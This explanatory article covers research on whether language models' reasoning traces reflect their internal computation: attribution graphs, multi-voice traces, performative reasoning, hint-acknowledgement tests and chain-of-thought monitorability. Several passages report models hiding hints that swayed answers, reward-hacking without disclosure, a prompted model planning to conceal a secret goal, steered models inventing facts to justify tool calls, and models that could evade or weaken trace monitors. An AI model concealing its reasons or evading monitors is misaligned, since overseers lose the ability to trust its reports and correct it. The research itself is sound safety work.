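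The last-digit feature is active in many texts that don't mention a sum, such as a reference list that cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995, so the feature helps to predict 1995 as the volume's year. When the researchers swapped it for a feature that handles two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year became 1998. It would be odd to say that whoever wrote the reference list did this sum. The feature looks like part of the simulator, which uses it for both the Assistant's answer and the reference list. By contrast, a human-like character would say that it had carried the 1.

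Such explanations are sometimes right. In another test, the researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia had been active before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of another illness it had also represented internally, so the stated reason matched a real cause of the original answer. The difference may arise because medical texts name the concept the network used, while few people describe adding the way the network does it.

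### How the tracing works

A single neuron in a language model typically takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues worked around this in four steps.

1. They trained a substitute for part of the network. It reproduces the output of the network's neurons with 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time.
2. They labelled features by looking at texts that activate them. For addition, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active.
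3. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer. They removed the weak influences and grouped similar features by hand. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph.
4. They went back to the original network, suppressed or replaced groups of features, and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

A prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas shows how the last step works. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento.

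The graph describes the substitute, an imperfect copy of the network, and terms that nobody can interpret fill the gaps between the two. The method also takes the network's attention as given, although attention moves information from one token to another. The researchers say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes capture only a small fraction of what the network does.

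They could therefore have missed a faint path that does carry the 1. The evidence for the last-digit path is stronger, because replacing its feature changed the year the original network predicted. All of this comes from one small model from 2024, and newer models may add differently.

### The same sum with a calculator

If Claude had used a calculator tool, the call log would contain the arguments 36 and 59 and the result 95. Anyone could run the call again, and a programmer could read the calculator's code to see how it adds. If Claude then said it had used a calculator, a reader could check the log to see whether that was true. To check Claude's actual claim that it carried the 1, researchers had to build a substitute for part of the network.

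But the log covers only what happens outside the network. The network still determines whether to make the call, writes the two numbers and turns the result into a reply, and these steps are as hard to observe as a sum it does internally. Claude 3.5 Haiku can also produce 95 without the tool, so only a replacement test would show whether the reply depended on it.

Researchers could refine that test to find out which of the two paths helps a model notice errors. They could compare its responses to a false result of 96, which conflicts with the last-digit path, and a false result of 15, which conflicts with the rough-size path. In the arithmetic tests by Yang and colleagues, models accepted a false result much less often when it had the wrong sign, which would make sense if models rely heavily on a rough estimate to check results.

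### Text as a report on a simulation

In its plain-language account of the tracing work, Anthropic says that talking to a model can reveal only so much about how it works, just as even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

Arun Jose had already made a more general argument in "Simulators show us behavioural properties by default", a post in the series *Alignment Stream of Thought*. People use text to describe their thoughts or events in the world, so Jose treats texts as logs of processes. A model trained on these logs learns to simulate the processes. A prompt works like a lens pointed at one part of the simulation, which the model then keeps describing. The reader sees how the simulated person or thing behaves, but not the mechanism behind the behaviour. Asking for a step-by-step explanation does not reveal the mechanism either, because the model then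 simulates somebody giving one.

Jose's evidence was that prompts with incorrect examples of reasoning had sometimes led to better results than prompts with carefully designed ones. If a model's written steps were its actual reasoning, the incorrect examples should have led it to wrong answers.

Jose thought one could in principle point the lens at the mechanism, but expected this to be very hard, partly because the real computation might be too long or complex for the space available. Jose thought this was probably not a problem in basic mathematics. The network adds 36 and 59 by working out that the total is near 92 and ends in 5. That method fits in a sentence, so lack of space can't be why the model left it out. The model instead gave the explanation a person would give, as the rest of Jose's argument predicts.

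The case gives less support to the idea that the text reports on a simulated process. If the network had been simulating an Assistant who carried the 1, some sign of carrying should have shown up when it produced the 95. Lindsey and colleagues found none, so the carrying may exist only in the written explanation. A fictionalist would not be surprised, because a novelist can write that a clerk carried the 1 without doing the sum that way.

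Fabien Roger replied that Jose's claim might hold for a perfect simulator but was almost surely false of current language models. Models do better on some tasks when they write out their steps than when developers have trained them to answer immediately. This remains true if somebody paraphrases the steps or writes some of them by hand. Roger concluded that in these cases the model uses the text to reason, much as a person does when thinking out loud. Roger shared Jose's general distrust of the justifications models give, but thought it unwarranted for many tasks.

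The paraphrasing result shows that the model relies on the meaning of the steps, not on a code hidden in their exact wording. The evaluation group METR (2025) describes a later Google DeepMind result that also supports Roger, in which traces were more faithful when the model needed them to complete the task.

The two positions are easier to reconcile in a longer calculation. Suppose a model cannot multiply 347 by 28 in one go, so it writes that 347 × 20 is 6,940 and 347 × 8 is 2,776, and then adds them to get 9,716. The network reads the two products from its context when it computes the total, and in that sense the text is part of the reasoning, as Roger says. But the trace doesn't show how the network added 6,940 and 2,776, and it may well have used rough sizes and last digits. A trace can therefore report the steps faithfully without showing how the network carried out each one.

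Jose later granted that in ordinary language models the text is weakly linked to the underlying reasoning, but expected fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to weaken the link further. Researchers can test how strong the link is by altering a reasoning trace or cutting it short.

### A correct trace and a reply that begins with "No"

In the second sum, reported by Marks and colleagues, someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5, with its reasoning turned on, whether 3 + 5 = 8. In the trace, the model checked the sum and wrote "Yes, that's correct." But its reply opened with "No" and called the equation incorrect, then said it was actually correct and apologised for the confusion.

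The trace does not explain that "No", because the opening of the reply did not come from the written reasoning. In Barez and colleagues' terms, it fails the requirement of causal dependence. The model seems to have a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic, and other researchers have documented similar reversals in several assistants. Once "No" is in the context, the natural continuation is a sentence that agrees with it, and the correction comes only after that sentence.

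People rarely contradict themselves like this about a simple fact, so Marks and colleagues ask whether the network was trying to portray a plausible character. They compare other mistakes that people would hardly make, such as miscounting the R's in "strawberry", to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known the right figure, or may have been using the digits to send readers a coded message. Only the coded message would be evidence against the persona selection model, because the line would then have a purpose other than portraying the character.

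Marks and colleagues' best guess about the reply on 3 + 5 is that the network was trying to portray the Assistant and failed. It may have learned that the Assistant answers "No" to simple questions of this kind, perhaps because they look like trick questions, but it has also learned that the Assistant is helpful and knowledgeable. The researchers compare the result to an actor who can't turn inconsistent stage directions into a believable performance.

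This is plausible, but a theory that allows for failed portrayals can explain almost any strange reply. A bias towards the word "No" unrelated to the character would produce the same text. Researchers could test the explanation by presenting the sum as part of a child's homework, where nobody would suspect a trick. If the "No" comes from the Assistant's wariness of trick questions, it should be less common there.

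### The Assistant's thoughts or an author's notes

The mismatch between trace and reply makes it harder to say what a trace is. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network treats the trace as the Assistant's thinking, like a soliloquy in a play, or as computation that helps simulate the Assistant, like the playwright's notes.

Marks and colleagues raise the question in connection with "neuralese", a language that models might develop in their traces and that people could not read. If the network treats the trace as the Assistant's thinking, the persona selection model predicts that the trace will stay legible, because a human-like character thinks in human language. Marks and colleagues do not spell out the alternative, but if a trace only has to help produce a good reply, and training rewards only the reply, nothing in that training keeps the trace readable. It could shrink into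 abbreviations or drift into strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which o3 has written.

| Question | If the trace is the Assistant's thinking | If the trace is a computation that helps to write the Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Does it stay legible during long reinforcement learning? | Yes | Only if something in training favours legible text |
| What makes its style change? | A change of character | A change of task |
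| Can an unreadable trace precede a fluent reply? | Rarely, since both come from the same character | Yes |

The last row describes a finding that Jose reported in 2025 in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which covers 14 models. Jose found that the traces of DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and of QwQ often included nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters, but the replies that followed were perfectly coherent. Claude models wrote much more legible traces.

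A later research note, *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, casts doubt on the figures for R1. Its author ran Jose's code on the same science questions, but with a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score was 2.30 instead of 4.30, and no trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original run. Some of the nonsense may therefore have come from how the original host ran the model rather than from R1's training.

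A readable reasoning trace is only weak evidence that the network treats it as the Assistant's thinking. A model that has learned from human writing will produce readable text for any purpose until something pushes it away from that. An unreadable trace would be better evidence that the network doesn't treat it as the Assistant's thinking, provided a technical fault didn't cause it.

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that models follow instructions less well in their reasoning traces than in their replies, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time when told, for example, to reason about genetics without the word "chromosome". The character follows such instructions easily in its replies, but this difference need not mean that the trace is separate from the character, since people also find it easier to avoid saying a word than to avoid thinking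 it.

One experiment shows that a model can write its trace as a character's private thoughts. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's trace with a remark about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and left a blank where the goal would go. The model filled in "making paperclips" and planned how to keep this hidden, then gave an ordinary, friendly reply. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude such a goal. Paperclips are a stock example in stories about AI takeover, so the network probably drew on those. But the researchers' opening words suggested a scheming character, so the experiment does not show how the network treats a trace that it starts itself.

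### Several voices in one trace

Both readings assume that a trace has one voice. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that a reasoning model's trace often resembles a discussion between several voices. They collected traces for 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count signs of conversation in each trace.

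The table shows how much more common three of these signs were in the reasoning models, in percentage points. It compares traces for the same problem and adjusts for their length.

| Sign of conversation | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Shifting to another point of view | 21.3 | 37.8 |
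| Reconciling conflicting views | 19.1 | 34.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 also showed more of this behaviour on harder problems. In a separate step, the judge estimated how many voices a trace contained, gave each one a personality profile and assigned every word to a voice. The judge found seven voices in a trace where DeepSeek-R1 was rewriting the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". One voice suggested new wordings, and another objected that "deep-seated" was not in the original. The judge found only one voice in DeepSeek-V3's trace for the same task.

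To check the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true number at 0.86. It assigned 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this check does not measure how often the judge would split one person's self-corrections, such as "Wait, that can't be right," into two voices.

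Two further experiments tested whether the conversational style helps the model to reason. The task was Countdown, a number puzzle. Given the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32, for example, a player can answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the researchers found a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. Strengthening it raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%. The traces also became more conversational, and the model checked its results more often.

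Suppressing the same feature reduced accuracy only to 23.8%, although it made the traces less conversational. If the model relied heavily on a discussion between voices, one might expect a larger drop. The gain could also come from extra checking, which doesn't require a second voice. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, checking and similar habits account for about a fifth of the gain, and a direct effect of the feature accounts for most of the rest.

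In the training experiment, they rewarded a base model with 3 billion parameters for correct answers and, to a small extent, for using the right format:

reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

This formula does not reward conversation, but the model began to ask itself questions and disagree with itself more often. By step 120, the judge found two distinct voices that used the word "we". That word is weaker evidence than it looks, since a single author of a mathematical proof also writes "we".

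The researchers also first trained some models on worked solutions written as dialogues and others on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the Qwen model trained on dialogues scored about 38% and the one trained on monologues 28%. The two later reached almost the same accuracy. With Llama models the gap kept growing, and after 150 steps the one trained on dialogues scored 40% and the one trained on monologues 18%.

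In a published review of the paper, the reviewer accepts that a conversational style helps models reason and learn, but not that this reveals distinct personalities inside them. When researchers strengthen the surprise feature, some unknown internal process could cause both the dialogue and the better reasoning. The reviewer adds that Kim and colleagues tested the personality scores less thoroughly than the judge's ability to tell speakers apart. The model may simply have learned that certain patterns of speech are useful. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion.

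### Looking for the voices inside the network

If the voices correspond to something in the network, its internal state should change when one voice takes over from another. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues looked for such changes in four open-weight models in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026). They defined eight roles from a theory of how people solve mathematical problems: interpreter, analyst, planner, solver, explorer, verifier, monitor and arbiter. For each role, they wrote one prompt to encourage it and one to discourage it, then took the difference between the network's average states under the two prompts, much as Gong and colleagues did for tool calls.

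They measured how far the network's state pointed along each of the eight directions at each token of a trace. They call the resulting curves a polylogue, and stress that they don't mean separate agents or voices. On average, the interpreter direction was strongest at the start of a response, and the arbiter direction, which corresponds to committing to an answer, was strongest at the end.

Another language model then labelled each paragraph of the trace with the role it seemed to express. The researchers ranked the eight directions by their strength in that paragraph, and the score was 1 divided by the rank of the labelled role's direction. If a paragraph was labelled as the verifier and the verifier's direction came second, the score was 1/2. Random ranking gives an average of 0.34. A tougher comparison uses the same ranking for every paragraph, with the most common role first.

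| Model | Match when ranking by how common each role is | Match when ranking by internal directions | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.35 | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.49 | 0.54 | 53.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.51 | 0.47 | 44.4% | 48.8% |

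The internal directions beat the tougher comparison in only two of the four models, so the role a reader sees in the text is a poor guide to which direction is strongest. The same paragraph can include exploring, solving and checking, which may explain part of the mismatch. The eight directions also overlap so much that they amount to only about two to four independent ones.

The polylogue could predict whether an answer would be correct. In the DeepSeek model, for example, a strong monitor direction at the last token predicted a wrong answer. But eight random directions predicted correctness about as well, so Herrmann and colleagues do not attribute the result to the roles themselves.

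The steering test in the last two columns strengthened or weakened particular roles in the paragraphs where the earlier analysis had linked those roles to right or wrong answers. Each model answered 504 questions, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 2 points. The gains in the Qwen and DeepSeek models could therefore be due to chance, but the loss of 14.5 points in Phi-4-reasoning is much too large for that.

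## Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Steering can show that an internal state affects an answer, but not when the network arrives at that answer. The timing limits what a trace can explain, because if the network already favours one option when the trace begins, the model did not find that option by writing the trace. The steps may still check or justify it.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this timing in *Reasoning Theater*. They call reasoning performative when the network is already confident of its answer but the text continues as if the question were open. Goodfire, the company where most of them work, studies the internals of neural networks. It explains on its web page about the study that the word refers to this mismatch and isn't an accusation of deception.

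### Predicting the answer from an unfinished trace

The researchers used the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Every question has four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time.

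At many points in each trace, they tried to predict which option the model would eventually choose. They did this in three ways:

- A probe read the network's internal states. Probes that looked at a single token did little better than guessing, with at most 31.85% correct. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and predicts the answer from the weighted combination.
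- Forced answering cut the trace short and made the model choose an option at once.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named an option only if the text pointed to one.

Reasoning appears performative when the probe and the forced answer indicate that the network could already give its answer, but the monitor indicates that a reader of the reasoning could not yet know it.

### Easy and hard questions

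On the easier questions, the best probe was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces (41%), its confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. The monitor could not identify the answer until later in the trace. On the harder questions, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1's probe, forced answers and monitor began near chance and rose together.

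To compare these patterns, Boppana and colleagues calculated

performativity rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

If the monitor's accuracy climbs steadily from 30% to 100% over a trace while the probe's climbs from 85% to 100%, the slopes are 0.70 and 0.15, and the rate is their difference, 0.55. If both climb from 30% to 100%, the rate is 0. The rate is not the share of the text that is performative.

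The researchers also tested stopping traces early and using the probe's answer. The DeepSeek-R1 figures below are for stopping at 95% confidence.

| Model and questions | Performativity rate | Reasoning tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easier | 0.417 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, harder | 0.012 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, easier | 0.435 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
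| gpt-oss-120b, harder | 0.227 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

On hard questions, the gap almost disappeared in DeepSeek-R1 but only halved in gpt-oss-120b. Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same easier questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

A likely reason for the extra text is that training rewards correct answers but gives a model little incentive to state its answer early or to stop writing once it has one.

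### When the remaining text was useful

A model's answer can still change after a probe has predicted it with high confidence. In one example, the question was what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first predicted option B, which would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as DeepSeek-R1 went through the options. At step 38, the difference between the two versions came up in the trace, and the probe's prediction changed to option C. Stopping the trace at 90% confidence would have given the wrong answer.

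On a history question about the term "New World Order", by contrast, the probe's confidence was above 90% before the trace began. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence did not change.

The accuracy figures roughly show how often the later text helps. DeepSeek-R1 lost about one in thirty of its correct answers when it was stopped early on the easier questions. Some of that loss may come from probe errors, because the researchers used the probe's prediction instead of the model's own reply.

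In DeepSeek-R1's traces on the easier questions, reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking occurred in 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout, and in 4.5% otherwise. But they did not reliably coincide with a shift in the probe's prediction. A "wait" is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question, but weak evidence that its answer changed at that sentence.

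### Hints that the trace leaves out

Even a trace that develops along with the answer can omit something that influenced it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in 2025 by planting hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes their experiment and repeats it on 12 open-weight models. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
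2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. The researcher keeps only the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. A judge checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The experiment measures the share of influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint. Barez and colleagues cite its rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it. When models learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning, their traces acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

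Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and the hints influenced 10,276 answers. The table gives the percentage of these answers whose trace acknowledged the hint, as judged by two methods. One searched for key phrases first and passed unclear cases to three judge models. The other used Claude Sonnet 4.

| Model | Key phrases, then three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
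| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2 | 73.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2 | 56.9 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1 | 62.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4 | 60.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |

With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model account for the difference. These rates therefore depend on the hint and the judge as well as the model. Across all the models, traces acknowledged a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

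A simple keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of replies. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a reply to a multiple-choice question may be too short to discuss sources. Either way, someone who sees only the reply can miss an influence that the trace mentions.

### A missing cause and an idle trace

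A trace that leaves out a hint can still affect the answer. Suppose a hint favours option C, and the model writes a calculation that reaches C through a dubious step without mentioning the hint. The hint may have led the model to write that step, and the step may in turn have produced the answer. By contrast, a trace is idle if a researcher could rewrite or delete it without changing the answer.

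| | Changing the steps changes the answer | Changing the steps does not change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The trace mentions the hint | The model works openly from the hint | The trace names a cause but does no work |
| The trace omits the hint | The hint may have shaped the steps | The steps neither name the cause nor affect the answer |

Hint experiments determine the row, and experiments that alter or cut the trace determine the column. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a similar distinction and argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Its tests also suggest that counting mentions may mislead, because a trace can name a hint that had no effect on the reasoning.

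Some influences on the answer bypass the trace. In a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, biased prompts changed the answers, but none of the traces mentioned the bias. According to the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, this rules out the simple picture where the question determines the trace and the trace alone determines the answer. The experiment doesn't show how much the trace contributes to the answer.

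Researchers can measure that contribution more directly by altering the traces. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on answers to mathematics questions. Many of the other steps did affect the answers.

### Tasks that need written steps

A hint that names the answer is so easy to use that a model doesn't need to write about it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested hints that take work to use. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B clues to the answers of mathematics problems that the models could not solve unaided. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, so a lucky guess was unlikely.

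The 131 clues ranged from trivial to complex. One was a programmer's note that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. For each clue, the researchers measured how confidently the model could work out the answer without writing anything first.

METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed written steps to use the clue. Only three had a trace that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one Chen and colleagues used, which requires the trace to acknowledge the clue. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a trace that does the sum correctly but says that the numbers came from a dream meets METR's standard, even though it gives a false source for them. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard, even with complex clues.

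METR also had o3 read the traces without seeing the clues. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. In these tests, an unnatural prompt had pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

Following an earlier Google DeepMind study of Gemini, Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar contrast between simple and harder hints in 11 newer models. With simple hints, models gave the hinted wrong answer without disclosing the hint more often than they gave that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required a calculation, the difference was at most 5 points. When models did follow these harder hints, they generally did the calculation in the trace.

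GPT-5.5's figure may be too high, because it presumably comes from summaries rather than raw traces. The rates for harder hints could be low because models can't use such hints silently, or just because they follow them less often.

Dhoot then measured how much each model needed its trace:

necessity = accuracy at decoding the hint with a trace − accuracy when answering at once

One hint gave the position of the answer as the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4. The product is 133,350 and the remainder is 2, which means option C if A is 0. Most models needed written steps for multiplications like this, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. As models become more capable, they may no longer need to write out their working for tasks that once required it.

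Yet models often wrote out calculations that they could have done silently. No combination of model and task had a concealment rate above 30%, even where the trace was unnecessary. Dhoot warns that models could stop writing out such calculations if developers optimised them against the monitors that read their traces.

### Measures for frontier models

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures two properties of reasoning traces. Legibility means that a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage means that the trace contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several frontier models scored highly on both in difficult tests. But a trace can be legible and complete without being the reasoning the network used to reach its answer. The method also does not test models that try to evade a monitor.

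Longer traces are not reliably better evidence. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that longer traces are generally more monitorable, but DiffusionGemma wrote shorter traces than a comparable Gemma model and was about as monitorable. Young found no consistent relationship between the length of a model's traces and how often the model acknowledged hints in them.

More recent results for a closed model are less favourable. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI calling GPT-6 Astra's drop in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI measured how much incriminating information about misbehaviour the traces contain, according to the definition quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI says its evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to, and that Astra is less likely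 overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

Forkast, a news site, attributes Astra's less legible traces to recurrent depth, which usually means that a network runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. This would let the model do more computation per token, so fewer tasks would require written steps. Forkast also reports that Astra followed instructions about how to write its trace 60.9% of the time, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control over its trace could more easily leave something out.

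### Tokens as state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, explain how a trace can help a model even if the trace doesn't describe what the network does. They imagine a person whose memory resets every ten seconds solving a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval, the person can read the board, think and add one word. The words have to let the person continue, but they don't have to record everything the person thought.

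A language model works in a similar way. Let Sₖ be all the text so far and M the network, including the random choice of a token. Then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. Each run of M can do only a limited amount of computation, and the text is the only thing that carries new information to the next run. In practice, software stores some internal results to save time, but the network could recompute them from the text.

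Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each one from those before it:

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

The program needs the first five numbers to get 42, so deleting or changing them would spoil the result. But the list doesn't contain the multiplications, so a reader couldn't be sure from the list alone how the program worked. The numbers are state, meaning what the next step needs, rather than a log of earlier steps.

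The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program would work just as well, but the list would mislead anyone who read the numbers literally. Levy and colleagues argue that a network could likewise use reasoning tokens to represent something other than what a reader takes them to mean.

This account also fits the timing in *Reasoning Theater*. If the network can work out an easy answer from the question, every later run can work it out again, and the trace doesn't have to record it. A hard problem produces intermediate results that no single run can recompute, so the model has to write them down in some form. METR could find those results in traces about complex clues.

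The account does not show that models use hidden codes. The earlier finding that paraphrased steps still help is evidence that ordinary meaning matters, and Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on human language may favour text that means what it appears to mean. Their general statement that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation is broader than METR's results support. A trace can report the main steps faithfully, as in the multiplication of 347 by 28.

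Researchers disagree about how much the wording of reasoning traces matters. Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that traces resemble mumbling to jog one's memory. His laboratory found that a model did no worse on a formal reasoning task when incorrect or irrelevant traces replaced correct ones. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could sometimes replace readable steps. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI maintains that the company's model reasons as a person would and says that some earlier critical results do not apply to models from GPT-5.5 onwards. The result with dots shows that readable text is not always necessary, but it is poor evidence about tasks in which the model has to store a particular number for later use.

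### The reason for a tool call

A call log can accurately record a tool's name, arguments and result without showing why the model called it. In their survey of execution provenance, Wang and colleagues say that trustworthy tool use requires tracing why an agent selected a tool and where the arguments came from. The reasoning trace may not show the reason, even though it is the obvious place to look, because the network may have chosen the tool before the trace began.

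Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks where the model has to decide whether any available tool suits the request. Linear probes predicted the decision from the network's state just before the first reasoning token, scoring above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The scores fell early in the trace and then recovered. The probe's predictions at the start and end of the trace agreed more than 80% of the time.

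A high probe score at the start does not prove that the model has already decided whether to call a tool. Some requests come with no suitable tool, or none at all, and the probe may partly be detecting that. The researchers therefore also steered the models along the difference between the average states for calls and non-calls, much as Gong and colleagues did with reasoning turned off. The table shows the results at the strongest setting, with 100 examples in each test.

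| Model and benchmark | Calls stopped | Calls started |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it cannot play the song. With steering, it reasons that the right action is to set the volume to 100, and makes that call. The log would record the call correctly, but the reason given in the trace leaves out the steering that caused the change.

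This was common when steering led the model to make a call. In 58 such cases from Qwen3-4B on When2Call, two judge models agreed on how the trace had changed. In 53 of them, the model invented facts, values or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it.

The written justification may still have helped steering produce a tool call. With reasoning turned off, steering at the same strength changed only 18% to 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions. But the researchers steered the model throughout its output, so a long trace also gave steering more opportunities to work. Steering is also an artificial cause, and a model may be better at reporting the reasons it has in normal use.

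Refusals can also be predicted early. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), probes at the first reasoning token predicted whether a model would refuse or comply, with scores between 0.840 and 0.948. The text of that token was a much weaker predictor.

Traces also omit how a tool's result affects the reply. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 open-weight models about various issues and also supplied information about the user's leanings, such as liberal or conservative. The same text came either at the end of the user's message or afterwards, as the result of a tool call. They then calculated

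unstated adoption = F × (1 − V)

where F is the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and V is the share of those answers whose trace states a decision to do so. If 50% of answers follow the preference and 60% of their traces say so, unstated adoption is 20%.

In all 15 models, the decision appeared in traces less often when the information came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1 32B. Unstated adoption was 3 to 21 points higher. Asking the models to name their sources narrowed this gap in seven models but widened it in four.

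In some of these traces, the user's preference may not have influenced the answer, so there would have been no influence to disclose. The researchers tested a preference for each side of every two-sided issue, so a model that took the same side regardless would match the preference half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model took a firm side without any information about the user. Reversing the preference in the tool's result would show which answers depended on it.

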